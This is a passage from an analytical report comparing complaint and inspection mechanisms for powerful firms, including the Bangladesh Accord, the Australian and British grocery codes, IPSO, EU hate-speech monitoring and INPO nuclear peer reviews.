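Many complaints fell outside the Accord's remit. Nearly a third of the first 1,329 were not about health and safety, and underpaid workers could get no help with their wages. In November 2025 the International Accord announced that its complaints system would also take complaints about wages, contracts, severance pay and basic labour rights, such as the right to join a union. The change was to start on 16 November with over 50 brands and 1,000 factories, and reach the rest from May 2026. By 4 February 2026 it was on hold, after factory owners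 objected.

### The unions' cases against two brands

In 2016 IndustriALL and UNI brought claims against two brands under the contract. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017), the unions alleged that each brand had failed to make its suppliers carry out repairs by the deadlines, and had failed to agree terms that let the suppliers afford the work. They asked the tribunal to declare that the brands had broken the contract, and to order them to set aside money for repairs and give workers extra pay for working in dangerous buildings.

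The contract required the unions to go first to the Accord's steering committee, which had three union representatives, three brand representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour. The committee had 21 days to decide by majority vote, and either side could then appeal to arbitrators. The committee could not agree on either case. In the second, all three union representatives found that the charge had merit and all three brand representatives found that it did not.

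The brands argued that the arbitrators had no case to hear, because a divided committee had made no decision to appeal. If this argument had succeeded, brand representatives could have blocked future cases by voting together. The arbitrators rejected the argument on 4 September 2017. They noted that the contract did not prescribe what a decision should contain, and that a limit of 21 days hardly suggested a long written procedure. The committee had investigated and discussed both charges and informed the parties of the outcome in writing, which the arbitrators accepted as enough.

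Both brands settled before the arbitrators decided whether they had broken the contract. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018) gives the dates for the first case. On 7 November 2017 the arbitrators ordered each side to hand over certain documents by 21 November. The parties asked for a pause two days after that deadline and reported a settlement on 15 December. The second brand settled in January 2018, two months before a scheduled hearing. The timing suggests that the brands wanted to avoid document disclosure and a hearing, although the parties gave no public reason.

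The terms of the first settlement are secret. In the second, the brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund run by the unions, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018). The $2 million comes to less than $13,400 per factory.

Croucher and colleagues report that when the unions filed the second case, in October 2016, none of the brand's known suppliers had finished its repairs, and each had at least one high-risk hazard. A year later, one supplier had completed more than 90% of its repairs, up from about 50%. Other factories also made progress that year, so the case may explain only part of the improvement.

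The settlements are good evidence that the contract could make a reluctant brand pay, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a brand refused to cooperate. The arbitrators never issued an award that a court might have had to enforce, and the two brands consented to arbitrate these particular disputes, though they claimed the arbitration clause was so deficient that it might be unworkable. The 2013 contract did not specify the country where arbitrations would have their legal seat. According to Croucher and colleagues, if a brand had refused to arbitrate, the unions would have had no national court to ask for an order compelling it. The 2018 version fixed this by placing arbitrations in The Hague under the Permanent Court of Arbitration. It also added the option of mediation, which should cost less.

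Cost is a serious obstacle for complainants. The unions had to deposit €150,000 at the start of the two cases, and each brand had to deposit €75,000. UNI Global Union credits the settlements to lawyers at Covington & Burling, who represented the unions for free. Croucher and colleagues conclude that the global federations could pursue such cases but local unions, which lack the staff and contacts, could not.

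The arbitrators also kept the brands' names secret. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2017) explains that they weighed the public's interest in the Accord against the contract's protection of the brands' reputations and business information. The public learned that a brand had paid $2.3 million, but shoppers could not tell which brand to avoid. Other brands now know that a breach may be expensive, but they have less reason to fear embarrassment.

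### Whether the factories became safer

A count of repairs does not show how many injuries they prevented. James and colleagues accept that the only reliable test is whether fires and collapses become much less common over time. The people they interviewed generally thought the factories had become safer, but several brands and officials of the main factory owners' association declined to take part.

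Sarah Ashwin, Naila Kabeer and Rachel Alexander of the London School of Economics interviewed 152 factory managers and surveyed 1,500 workers. Of the managers, 81% named better safety as the industry's most important change since Rana Plaza. Among workers in factories with independent inspections, 96% said they felt safe, and 90% said they could refuse to enter a building that seemed unsafe. Interviewers spoke to the workers at home, where managers could not easily listen in. But workers can't see whether a column is strong enough, so their confidence is better evidence of how managers treat them than of whether the building is sound.

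Mostly North American companies created a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, in the same year as the Accord. The Alliance also had factories inspected and required repairs, and it called its terms legally binding. But the companies controlled it, with no union members and no independent chair, and each brand could choose the inspectors for its suppliers. Croucher and colleagues regard the Accord's legal basis as the crucial reason for its success, but the survey cannot confirm this because many factories belonged to both schemes and workers' answers for the two are combined.

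The overlap between the Alliance and the Accord did allow outsiders to check the Alliance's claims. According to James and colleagues, the Alliance published too little for campaigners to follow repairs at its factories, so the campaigners used the Accord's reports on the factories the two shared.

The Accord's record also bears on a dispute about how brands should deal with suppliers. The political scientist Richard Locke and his colleagues argue that policing factories works badly because buyers often have less power than people assume, audits produce unreliable information and threats are a poor motive. They want buyers and suppliers to solve problems together instead. James and colleagues reply that policing may have failed elsewhere because nobody paid for enough of it. The Accord had over 100 engineers, so this is a reasonable inference. But the Accord also differed from ordinary audits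 in its contract, its publicity and the role of unions, and no one has measured how much each of these contributed.

The effects on pay and jobs are less clear. Covered factories reported better wages and working conditions in the LSE survey, but well-run factories may already have been more likely to win orders from these brands. Workers still complained of low wages, compulsory overtime and abusive managers. The main benefit for jobs may have been the brands' promise to keep buying from Bangladesh when people in the industry feared for its future. Some managers also saw safety as a selling point.

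### Who pays, and who has the right to decide

Factory owners object most strongly to the cost. Managers told the LSE researchers that buyers were paying lower prices for clothes even as safety costs rose, and none of the 152 managers reported receiving a loan or other help with repairs. The Accord's records from 2016 mention help from brands in 55 of 1,361 repair finance plans, or 4%. At that rate, about six of the 152 managers would have reported help, although the survey also included factories that supplied only Alliance companies.

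Ineke Zeldenrust of the Clean Clothes Campaign, which signed the Accord as a witness, questioned the managers' account in a published reply. By October 2018 brands and suppliers had confirmed 1,645 finance plans, but the Accord had received only 127 requests for help. She asked why, if so many factories needed money, they had not requested it. She said brands probably gave more help than the records showed, but she too believed that a lack of money was delaying repairs.

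Alexander answered that some factories had not wanted to officially report a lack of support, because it might damage their relationship with buyers. Others found the available loans too expensive or could not produce the necessary documents. The unions can complain, as they did in 2016, without putting orders at risk, but they need to find out about the problem first.

Owners and the government also saw the Accord as foreign interference. Kabeer's history helps explain why. In 1985 Britain, France and the United States limited clothing imports from Bangladesh, and within three months around two-thirds of its factories had closed, putting over 100,000 women out of work. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 1992 would have banned goods made with child labour, and Bangladeshi employers responded by dismissing large numbers of children, with no plan for what would happen to them. Kabeer argues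 that protecting jobs at home was a major motive for Western unions' campaigns for labour standards in those years. An agreement between foreign brands and Swiss-based unions was likely to arouse the same suspicion.

The Accord's supporters could reply that its inspectors largely applied Bangladesh's own building code and that government representatives sat on its advisory board. The government was also not a neutral judge of the scheme. Interviewees told James and colleagues that half of the country's politicians had ties to the garment industry, mostly as owners. But the government's opposition mattered whatever its motives. After the brands and unions renewed the Accord in 2018, the Bangladesh High Court threatened to close the Accord's Dhaka office.

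### The handover to the Sustainability Council

In June 2020 a new Bangladeshi body, the Ready-Made Garment Sustainability Council, took over the inspections, training and complaints. Apparel Resources reports that brands, unions and business associations are equally represented on its board. Factory owners had no vote on the old steering committee, but through the associations they now help govern the body that inspects them.

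The brands' obligations changed less. They are still set out in a contract with the unions, though a new agreement replaced the earlier one in 2021. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the new agreement kept the brands' enforceable commitments, independent oversight, and the duties to pay adequate prices and drop factories that refuse to operate safely.

The dispute over the wider complaint right shows what owners can do with their new position. The Council's spokesperson told The Financial Express that the board had approved the change on 20 October (*BGMEA, RSC at odds over expansion*, 2025). Mohammad Hatem, who sits on the board and leads the knitwear manufacturers' association, said his side had not agreed. He argued that the Council had no authority beyond safety and that the industry could not bear the cost while buyers refused to pay fair prices. The main garment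 manufacturers' association then told its members not to answer the Council's letters about non-safety complaints. The International Accord announced that the extension was on hold and that any rollout would follow a plan approved by the Council's board.

This single dispute about new powers does not show that the Council's engineers have become more lenient about fire doors. In another Financial Express report, a garment company's managing director instead complained that the Council had not finished its inspection and repair work on time. Giving owners board seats may also have made the scheme more acceptable in Bangladesh than a foreign-run office would have been. But owners can now resist a measure in the boardroom as well as by telling factories to ignore it.

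The current agreement for Bangladesh runs until 31 December 2026, and the brands and unions are preparing to negotiate a renewal. IndustriALL wants the new agreement to cover more and to broaden the right to complain.

### Why the model is hard to copy

The Accord depended on a disaster that consumers could see and connect with the clothes they bought. Even then, the brands signed only after a large joint campaign by unions and other organisations. Croucher and colleagues point out that companies in many other sectors have less to fear from consumers. They also think building safety is an easier subject for agreement than workers' freedom to join unions, because employers care more about safety.

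Money and clear standards mattered too. The Accord spent about $11 million a year, roughly $5.50 for each of the two million workers it then covered. Its engineers could check a building against an agreed code, whereas a promise to treat workers with respect would be much harder to inspect. The unions were also able to sign a contract, investigate a breach and find lawyers willing to work without pay.

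Suppliers also had few other places to sell. The Accord covered about half of the country's garment workers, and managers told the LSE researchers that they had "no choice" but to comply if they wanted to keep their buyers. Brands, however, can buy elsewhere. Business Standard's *Global brands move Bangladesh orders worth millions to India amid unrest* cites factory owners who said brands had moved about $254 million of orders out of the country in 18 days. The brands did so because of labour unrest and rising costs, but they could avoid safety costs in the same way if an agreement covers only one country.

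The Accord put pressure on factories mainly through the companies that bought from them. A powerful firm that sells to millions of separate customers has no buyer with that kind of influence, so a similar agreement would need someone else who could impose a comparable loss on the firm.

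## Complaints against a few powerful firms: supermarkets, newspapers and online platforms

When a few firms dominate a market, the people with the best grounds for complaint often depend on the firm they would complain about. A jam maker who brings a case against a supermarket, for example, risks sales to her biggest customer. The unions behind the Bangladesh Accord could bring a case against a brand without risking any sales.

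Suppose the jam maker earns a profit of $1 million a year, 38% of it from one supermarket, which wrongly deducts $50,000 from her invoices. She thinks a complaint has a 60% chance of getting the money back, so she expects to gain $30,000 by complaining. If there is a 10% chance that the supermarket responds by dropping her for a year, she also expects to lose 10% of $380,000, or $38,000. The expected loss is larger than the expected gain, so she does not complain. If she earned equal amounts from ten supermarkets, the expected loss would be $10,000, and she would complain.

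In general, complaining pays only if

q × D > r × s × M,

where D is the sum in dispute, q is the chance of recovering it, r is the chance that the firm retaliates by dropping the complainant, s is the firm's share of her profit, and M is her total profit for the period she would be without its business. Concentration raises s. It may also raise r, since a firm with thousands of suppliers can replace one of them easily.

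A supplier may also be as easy to identify as a worker in a small workplace, for example if the supermarket buys ginger from only two growers. A dominant firm can outspend almost anyone, and its lawyers deal with the same rules every week, while a small supplier may read them for the first time when something goes wrong.

### Australia's voluntary grocery code

Australia's Food and Grocery Code gave suppliers several ways to complain, but suppliers hardly used the formal ones. The supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths developed the code with the grocery manufacturers' trade body, and the government gave it legal form in 2015. It covered matters such as late payment, contributions to promotions and "delisting" (dropping a supplier's product). Aldi signed first, then Coles and Woolworths, and later the wholesaler Metcash. The four held 82.5% of the market in 2024, according to the Food and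 Grocery Code Independent Reviewer (2025), and Woolworths alone held 38%.

The code bound any company that signed it, but a signatory could withdraw by writing to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the competition regulator. The ACCC could take a signatory to court for a breach but could not seek a penalty.

Each company appointed and paid its own "Code Arbiter", who investigated suppliers' complaints and could propose compensation of up to A$5 million or a change to the contract. A supplier who thought the arbiter had mishandled her complaint could go to the Independent Reviewer, a government appointee who could recommend that the arbiter reconsider it. She could also ask for mediation or arbitration, and the company had to take part in good faith.

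The arbiter for Coles received three formal complaints in 2020–21 and two in 2021–22. Apart from one doubtful case at Woolworths, these were the only formal complaints the arbiters reported in four years. There were none in 2023–24, although many suppliers reported problems in the reviewer's confidential survey. The table's figures for the number of responses reporting an issue are calculated from the published percentages.

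| Company | Survey responses, 2023–24 | Share reporting an issue | Responses reporting an issue | Formal complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woolworths | 345 | 36% | about 124 | 0 |
| Coles | 348 | 32% | about 111 | 0 |
| Metcash | 211 | 26% | about 55 | 0 |
| Aldi | 275 | 18% | about 50 | 0 |

Fear does not explain all of this gap. Since 2022 suppliers had also been able to raise problems with the arbiters informally, and the reviewer thought many preferred to do so. A phone call may be enough to resolve a late payment, for example. But in 20% of responses, suppliers named fear of retribution as an obstacle to raising a problem with a company's buyers. In 9% to 25%, depending on the company, they named it as an obstacle to approaching the arbiter. A third said their fear had grown over the year.

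Craig Emerson, an economist and former minister, reviewed the code for the Australian government. He concluded in the *Independent Review of the Food and Grocery Code of Conduct* (Australian Treasury, 2024) that fear of retribution was a major obstacle to the code's effectiveness. Some suppliers also distrusted arbiters paid by the supermarkets. The ACCC told him that it received very few complaints itself, but that this did not necessarily mean the code was protecting suppliers.

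Retaliation by a supermarket is hard to prove because it can look like ordinary business. One submission to the review gave the examples of cutting a supplier's promotions from twelve a year to eight, or giving its products 10% less shelf space. A buyer could do either because sales were poor. The ACCC therefore thought a separate ban on retribution would be difficult to enforce, and advised against one. Emerson instead recommended a broader version of the existing rule, under which retribution counts as evidence that a supermarket has not acted in good faith. Growers of fresh food are especially vulnerable because they have only days to find another buyer if an order falls unexpectedly.

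Emerson's main recommendation was to make the code mandatory for supermarket companies with annual revenue above A$5 billion, with heavy penalties for breaches. For the most harmful breaches, the maximum penalty would be the greatest of A$10 million, three times the gain from the breach or, if nobody could determine the gain, 10% of a year's turnover. Metcash argued that the case for a mandatory code had not been made. Several signatories later questioned whether the code's benefits would still exceed its costs, and some feared that penalties would damage good relationships with suppliers.

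Penalties don't solve the problem of suppliers staying silent, though, and the review acknowledged that the ACCC would usually need a supplier willing to testify in court. Emerson therefore proposed letting suppliers and supermarket staff report to the ACCC anonymously. Several reports about one buyer could lead the ACCC to investigate and use its legal powers to demand information. He also wanted supermarkets to stop rewarding buyers in ways that conflicted with the code, and wanted senior managers to monitor how buyers treated any supplier who had pursued a complaint through mediation or arbitration.

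Part of the new system still depends on voluntary promises. Australia's constitution does not allow a mandatory code to impose binding arbitration, so Emerson asked the four companies to accept it voluntarily. They agreed in principle to pay small suppliers up to A$5 million if an independent arbitrator ordered it.

The mandatory code took effect on 1 April 2025. The first annual report under it, by the Food and Grocery Code Supervisor (2026), shows that the share of Woolworths suppliers reporting no issues rose from 64% to 73%. But the survey covers the 2024–25 financial year, and the code was in force for only the last three months of that year, so it can't explain much of the improvement.

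The supervisor also warns that the slightly better score on retribution should be "viewed with caution", because suppliers' written answers were less positive. Some described a supermarket that accepts a price increase from a supplier but keeps its shelf price the same. Its margin on the product shrinks, and it later cites this as a reason to cancel promotions or threaten delisting. Each decision looks reasonable on its own. An investigator would need the supermarket's records and would have to follow a product over many months to see the connection.

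### Britain's grocery adjudicator

Britain had already tried a code that relied on suppliers to complain. In 2002 its four largest supermarket chains gave the government formal undertakings to follow a code of practice. A supplier had to take a dispute to the supermarket first and could then ask for mediation. The Office of Fair Trading, a competition regulator, reviewed the code two years later and found that suppliers were afraid to use it.

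In 2008 a Competition Commission inquiry found that some large retailers were passing excessive risks and unexpected costs to their suppliers. The government made a new code compulsory for the largest grocery retailers, and in 2013 it created the Groceries Code Adjudicator to enforce it. The code now covers fourteen retailers, and the competition authority considers adding any others whose annual UK grocery sales exceed £1 billion.

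The adjudicator can investigate a retailer whenever it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, so no supplier has to make a named complaint. The law also requires the adjudicator to protect the anonymity of suppliers who want it. After an investigation, the adjudicator can make recommendations, require the retailer to publish details of the breach, or fine it up to 1% of its UK turnover.

Most problems never reach an investigation by the Groceries Code Adjudicator, whose annual report (2026) describes three stages for handling them. Suppose several bakers report that a retailer pays them late. The adjudicator first tells the retailer's compliance officer about the problem without revealing who complained. The officer does not report to the retailer's buyers. The adjudicator then asks the officer to investigate and report back. If the late payments continue, the adjudicator takes formal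 action. In response to such requests, retailers have changed their procedures, retrained buyers and repaid suppliers.

Protecting suppliers' anonymity limits how the adjudicator can act on complaints. It contacts a retailer only when this would not breach the supplier's confidentiality. If only one baker could have made a complaint, for example, the adjudicator may have to wait until others report something similar. The adjudicator also does not give opinions on individual disputes, to avoid prejudging a case that might later go to arbitration or lead to an investigation. A supplier that wants a binding ruling can ask for arbitration, but this reveals its identity to the retailer. The adjudicator lists 15 arbitrations in total and accepted only one in the year to March 2026.

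Adjudicators have opened three investigations, into Tesco in 2015, the Co-op in 2018 and Amazon in 2025. They found that Tesco had delayed payments to suppliers, and that the Co-op had delisted products and changed supply terms without reasonable notice. Neither company was fined. The power to fine took effect only after Tesco's breaches.

The Amazon investigation concerns late payments between March 2022 and June 2025. It also covers how Amazon handled deductions from invoices and whether it used settlements over deductions in commercial negotiations. Amazon made some changes before the investigation began, but the adjudicator still had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. The Groceries Code Adjudicator promised in its *Notice of investigation* (2025) that no supplier who gave evidence would be named or identifiable to Amazon. The investigation was still open in July 2026, more than a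 year after it began.

Suppliers had rated Amazon poorly in confidential surveys well before then. Retail Systems' *Amazon ranks last for third year in UK grocery supplier compliance survey* (2025) appeared a week after the investigation began. In the 2026 survey, 69% of Amazon's suppliers said it mostly or consistently followed the code, compared with 89% for the next-lowest retailer. A survey lets thousands of suppliers criticise a retailer at little risk and helps the adjudicator decide where to look, though it can't prove a breach.

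The surveys also suggest that retailers treat suppliers better than they did when the adjudicator's office was new. Nearly four in five suppliers reported a problem under the code in 2014, compared with 33% in 2024, 30% in 2025 and 32% in 2026. The suppliers who answer may not be typical, and other things changed over those years, including the list of retailers. The long fall is still encouraging, though the share has barely changed since 2024. Late payment was the most common complaint in 2026, reported by 14% of suppliers, up from 11% a year earlier.

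In 2026, 60% of suppliers were willing to report a problem to the adjudicator, the highest share on record. Of the other 40%, who were unwilling or unsure, 38% feared that the retailer would find out and that their business would suffer. That is about 15% of all suppliers (0.40 × 0.38), even though the adjudicator has had a legal duty to keep their names secret for more than a decade.

The adjudicator's small budget may also limit what the office can do. Retailers paid a levy of £2.2 million for 2025–26, and in January 2026 the office needed a £500,000 government loan. The office lists high staff turnover among its main risks. One advantage of the levy over the fees that Australian supermarkets paid their arbiters is that retailers can't avoid it by choosing a more lenient adjudicator. The UK government's *Statutory review of the Groceries Code Adjudicator*, published in April 2026, found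 the office "broadly effective".

Some suppliers take a retailer to court under their own names. W. Clappison Ltd sued Aldi, and in June 2025 the High Court allowed the adjudicator to join the case to help interpret the code. The case then ended without a judgment that could have guided other suppliers.

### IPSO and the British press

Most people who complain about a newspaper don't sell anything to it, so they have less to fear than a supplier complaining about a supermarket. But the complaints body may depend on the publishers it regulates. The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) began work in 2014, after a public inquiry into phone hacking and other misconduct by British newspapers. Its authority comes from contracts with publishers, who choose whether to join, and the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* never joined.

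Under these contracts, IPSO judges complaints against the Editors' Code, which covers matters such as accuracy and privacy. It can order a newspaper to publish a correction or a ruling. It can also open a standards investigation into a publisher's wider conduct and impose a fine of up to £1 million. Like the grocery adjudicator, IPSO has a code to enforce and penalties to impose, but it has used its strongest powers much less.

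The following figures come from the Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026), and the percentages are calculated from them. A royal charter created the panel to assess press regulators, and IPSO has never sought its recognition.

| Year | Complaints rejected or assessed | Upheld at a hearing | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,876 | 52 | 0.7% |
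| 2024 | 6,524 | 43 | 0.7% |
| 2025 | 6,284 | 53 | 0.8% |

IPSO may uphold a low share of complaints for reasons other than leniency. Many people may object to an article's tone or politics, which an accuracy rule does not cover, and hundreds may complain about the same article. The panel's more serious criticism is that IPSO has never opened a standards investigation or fined anyone. The panel adds that IPSO can't require a publisher to apologise, and that individual complainants have to do too much of the work of pursuing a case and showing harm.

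Sparkes and Chivers (2026) argue in *Untrusted and unaccountable* that the publishers designed IPSO to be weak. IPSO can open a standards investigation only if breaches are both serious and systemic, so neither a single terrible article nor a hundred small errors would qualify. Sparkes and Chivers think that either condition should be enough. They also object that newspaper editors write the code. They campaign for tougher regulation and go further than the panel, but nobody disputes that IPSO has imposed no fines and opened no standards investigations in more than eleven years.

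IPSO says in its defence that most of its work happens without formal punishment. According to its 2025 figures, reported in journalism.co.uk's *IPSO Annual Report*, it investigated 555 complaints and resolved more than two-thirds in favour of the public. That is at least 370 complaints, but IPSO upheld only 53 at a hearing, so most of the favourable results must have come from settlements, corrections or other outcomes without an upheld ruling.

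For many complainants, a prompt correction is probably better than a ruling that comes months later. But when a newspaper settles a complaint, the public often doesn't learn whether it broke the code. A publisher could repeatedly make the same kind of mistake and settle each time, leaving few findings as evidence of a systemic problem.

In 2024 the *Jewish Chronicle* published disputed articles about the war in Gaza by a freelance journalist. Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors’ Code breaches in 2025* reports that IPSO looked into the matter and was satisfied with the paper's response, which was to remove the articles quickly and apologise. IPSO then worked closely with the paper and published a statement about its standards. Like IPSO, the grocery adjudicator prefers cooperation to punishment, but it has opened a formal investigation when cooperation failed, which IPSO has never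 done.

Funding may contribute to this, because IPSO needs publishers to agree to provide it. In 2024 they agreed to a new funding settlement, which IPSO's *10 years of regulated journalism* presents as a renewed commitment to independent regulation. If a large group left after a heavy fine, IPSO would lose that group's funding and its authority over the group's newspapers. This risk gives IPSO a reason for caution that a regulator with a compulsory levy doesn't have, though it doesn't prove that money influences any particular decision.

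### Test complaints about online hate speech

Outsiders can check an online platform's promise by making complaints themselves. In May 2016 Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft and YouTube signed a voluntary code with the European Commission. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) describes it as a three-page document with 12 commitments. The main one was to review most reports of hate speech within 24 hours and remove the content if it was hate speech.

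Civil-society groups across the European Union test the platforms using a common method outlined in the European Commission's *EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*. A group reports posts that it believes are illegal, then records whether the platform removes them and how long it takes to review the report. The groups don't have to wait for complaints from victims, who may be too frightened or discouraged to come forward. They also know how many reports they made, so they can calculate a response rate rather than only count complaints.

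| Test | Share of reported content removed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 28% |
| 2020 | 71% |
| 2022 | about 64% |
| 2025 | 60.6% |

The first two figures come from Agence Europe, which adds that the share of reports reviewed within 24 hours rose from 40% to 90% over the same period. Electron Libre's *Online hate moderation* gives the two later removal rates. By 2025 platforms were reviewing only 57.7% of reports within 24 hours. Public testing may have encouraged the early improvement, but the platforms also faced possible new laws, and no comparison group shows what they would have done without the tests. The later decline shows that repeated testing alone does not keep standards high.

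Removal rates are also an imperfect measure of whether a platform keeps its promise, because it promised to remove only content that broke the rules. A platform that deleted every reported post would score 100% even if many of the posts were lawful. Digital Watch's *EU monitoring highlights platform performance under revised hate speech code* notes that a significant share of cases was in dispute in the 2025 test, which ran in November and December. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026), 241 of the 362 reports TikTok received were valid. The kinds of posts that groups report can also change from one test to the next, so a fall of a few percentage points in the removal rate may not mean that platforms have become less careful.

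The TikTok results also show why testers should not always identify themselves. TikTok removed 83.8% of the content that groups reported through special channels for recognised organisations, but only 67.7% of what they reported through the ordinary channels. Expert groups may make clearer reports when they use a special channel, or TikTok may give those reports more attention. Either way, a test that used only the special channels would have exaggerated how well TikTok responds to ordinary users.

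An average across platforms can hide large differences between them. *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), by INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate, found that Facebook removed 60.4% of the content its members reported, Instagram 39.2% and YouTube 26.9%. Facebook and Instagram differed even though they have the same owner and made the same promise. INACH campaigns against online hate and may consider more content illegal than the platforms do. Publishing the reported posts, or letting an independent lawyer review a sample, would help settle such disagreements.

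In January 2025, at the platforms' request, EU authorities endorsed a revised code of conduct on illegal hate speech under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Signatories commit to letting a network of expert non-profit and public bodies monitor them (Lacourt, 2025, *Revised code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*). The companies also publish assessments of their own performance. In *First results published under revised Code of Conduct*, the European Commission invites others to use the results to identify gaps before the 2026 test. CADE's *First results published under revised EU code on illegal hate speech* lists Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube as the platforms that received reports in the first test under the revised code.

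### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to hear appeals against its own decisions. The board began accepting cases in October 2020. A user who disagrees with Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up can appeal to the board after asking Meta to reconsider. The board chooses which appeals to hear. By the end of 2021, it had received more than a million appeals and published 20 decisions.

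Meta's Oversight Board can't provide a remedy for most users, and it tries to choose cases that raise wider questions. Meta has to follow the board's ruling on an individual post unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general policies, which could help millions of users. Meta has to respond to these recommendations but can refuse them.

Meta pays for the board through a trust. It committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, and it can't take back money it has already put in. This makes it harder for Meta to punish an unwelcome ruling by suddenly cutting the board's funding than it would be if Meta paid a yearly fee. But the board will eventually need more money, and Meta has no legal duty to provide it.

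### Reducing the complainant's risk

Anonymity would make the jam maker's complaint worthwhile if it cut the chance of retaliation below $30,000 / $380,000, or about 8%. But her decision depends on her own estimate of that chance, so a promise of secrecy has to be believable as well as true. Anonymity also makes it harder to compensate her individually, because a supermarket can't repay a particular deduction without learning whose invoice it was. But it can instead repay every supplier that lost money in the same way, which compensates the complainant without identifying her.

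Complaints by organisations work especially well for hate speech because anyone can see a public post. A trade association, however, can see a supplier's invoices only if the supplier shares them, so it needs members who trust it. It also needs to combine evidence from several members, or the supermarket may work out which supplier is behind the complaint.

Regulators that can investigate on their own initiative don't need a complainant to take the lead, but they may not use the power. Britain's grocery adjudicators opened three investigations in thirteen years, and IPSO opened none in eleven. The adjudicator needs only reasonable grounds to suspect a breach and is funded by a compulsory levy, while IPSO has a higher threshold and relies on publishers choosing to remain members. Two bodies are too few to show which difference matters more. A scheme's designer can settle both points before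 firms sign, when the firms may be more willing to accept strict terms than after a scandal.

Test complaints nearly eliminate the risk of retaliation, but they only work if an outsider can create the situation that the promise covers. An outsider can report a post to YouTube, but can't pose as a supermarket's long-standing supplier to test whether it delists suppliers unfairly. To check promises about the treatment of suppliers, a regulator could instead take a random sample of the supermarket's dealings with them and compare its payments and delistings with its contracts. Because the sample would include suppliers who had never complained, appearing in it would not identify anyone as a complainant.

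## Inspecting a few wealthy firms: nuclear operators and internet companies

Inspectors can investigate without waiting for a frightened supplier or user to come forward. They can also look more closely when an industry has only a few firms. A body with 100 inspectors could assign 20 of them to each of five companies all year. If it had to watch 5,000 companies, each inspector would have 50 and could spend about a week at each.

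Firms in a small industry may also have more reason to watch each other. Suppose an accident at one firm would cost the others $10 billion in lost sales and new regulation. Better inspection that cut the yearly chance of that accident by one percentage point would be worth $100 million a year to them. Split among 20 firms, that is $5 million each, which is a good reason to pay for inspections and confront a careless competitor, but among 2,000 it is $50,000 each, and a firm will probably leave the confrontation to somebody else.

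This reasoning fails if the careless firm's customers move to its competitors, who then profit from the accident. Firms that would all suffer from bad publicity share a reason to hide problems as well as to fix them.

Having few firms to inspect can also weaken the inspector. An audit company with 500 clients paying equal fees loses 0.2% of its income if one leaves over a strict report, while a company with five loses 20%. An inspected firm's engineers know where its weak points are, and most outsiders with the same skills work for its competitors. A rich firm can pay lawyers to dispute what its promise covered, which documents the inspector may read and how she words her findings. If her budget is small, she may drop a finding that she can't afford to defend.

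She also has little to compare the firm with. Suppose a careful firm has a 10% chance of a serious incident each year and a careless one has a 20% chance. Over five years, the careful firm has a 41% chance of at least one incident (1 − 0.9⁵), and the careless firm has a 33% chance of none (0.8⁵). The difference would be obvious among a thousand firms, but with only one of each, the careless firm could have the cleaner record.

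### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission called for strict public regulation and said the industry should also set and police its own standards. That December the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, checks whether plants obey the law, while INPO checks whether they meet standards it develops with its members, which often go further than the law.

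Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO. It had 22 members in January 2025, according to its own chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The members' chief executives dominate its board, and members' dues provide most of its budget of about $110 million.

The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 studied INPO to see whether oil companies could copy it. The commission's chapter *Changing Business as Usual* describes an inspection team of about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were utility employees who joined for that visit only and could not work for the utility under inspection.

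The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks at the site. It watched operators respond to emergencies in a simulator, examined maintenance and training, and looked at how the plant handled its own mistakes. It then spent a week writing its report, and perhaps another reviewing it with INPO's president. INPO discouraged inspectors from working through a checklist, because a plant can satisfy every item and still be badly run.

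INPO still makes a major visit to each plant about every two years, but it now alternates full peer reviews with visits by smaller teams, whose size depends on the plant's record. Between visits, INPO staff follow each plant's operating data and send its managers a summary twice a quarter. One staff member typically monitors about six plants, so a decline shouldn't go unnoticed until the next visit.

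INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It tells the utility's chief executive the results at a meeting after the visit, and the plant has to say how it will correct any problems. INPO does not publish the grades. It argues that staff speak frankly only if they trust inspectors to use the information privately, and it expects members to keep its reports out of lawsuits.

According to the oil-spill commission, INPO's president gathers the plants' chief executives in a private room at a yearly conference and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose plant has received a 4 must explain it there. A 5 triggers a shutdown, and the commission reported that no site had received one since the late 1980s. Around 40% of sites received a 1, and 10% to 15% received a 3 or a 4. At the larger conference dinner, INPO names only the plants with a 1.

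INPO gets much of its influence from the attention of chief executives. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units but knew less about some of its coal units. He also said utility executives immediately returned calls from INPO's head.

### What a bad grade costs

A poor grade also raises a utility's insurance costs. Utilities insure their plants against damage and lost production through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges less for plants with top grades. The insurer also requires utilities to belong to INPO or show that they have equally good oversight from another body. When the oil-spill commission wrote its report, no utility had ever tried to do without INPO. The commission reported that the insurer could look at the grades but did not receive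 copies. INPO later wrote that its members had authorised it to share copies of its reports.

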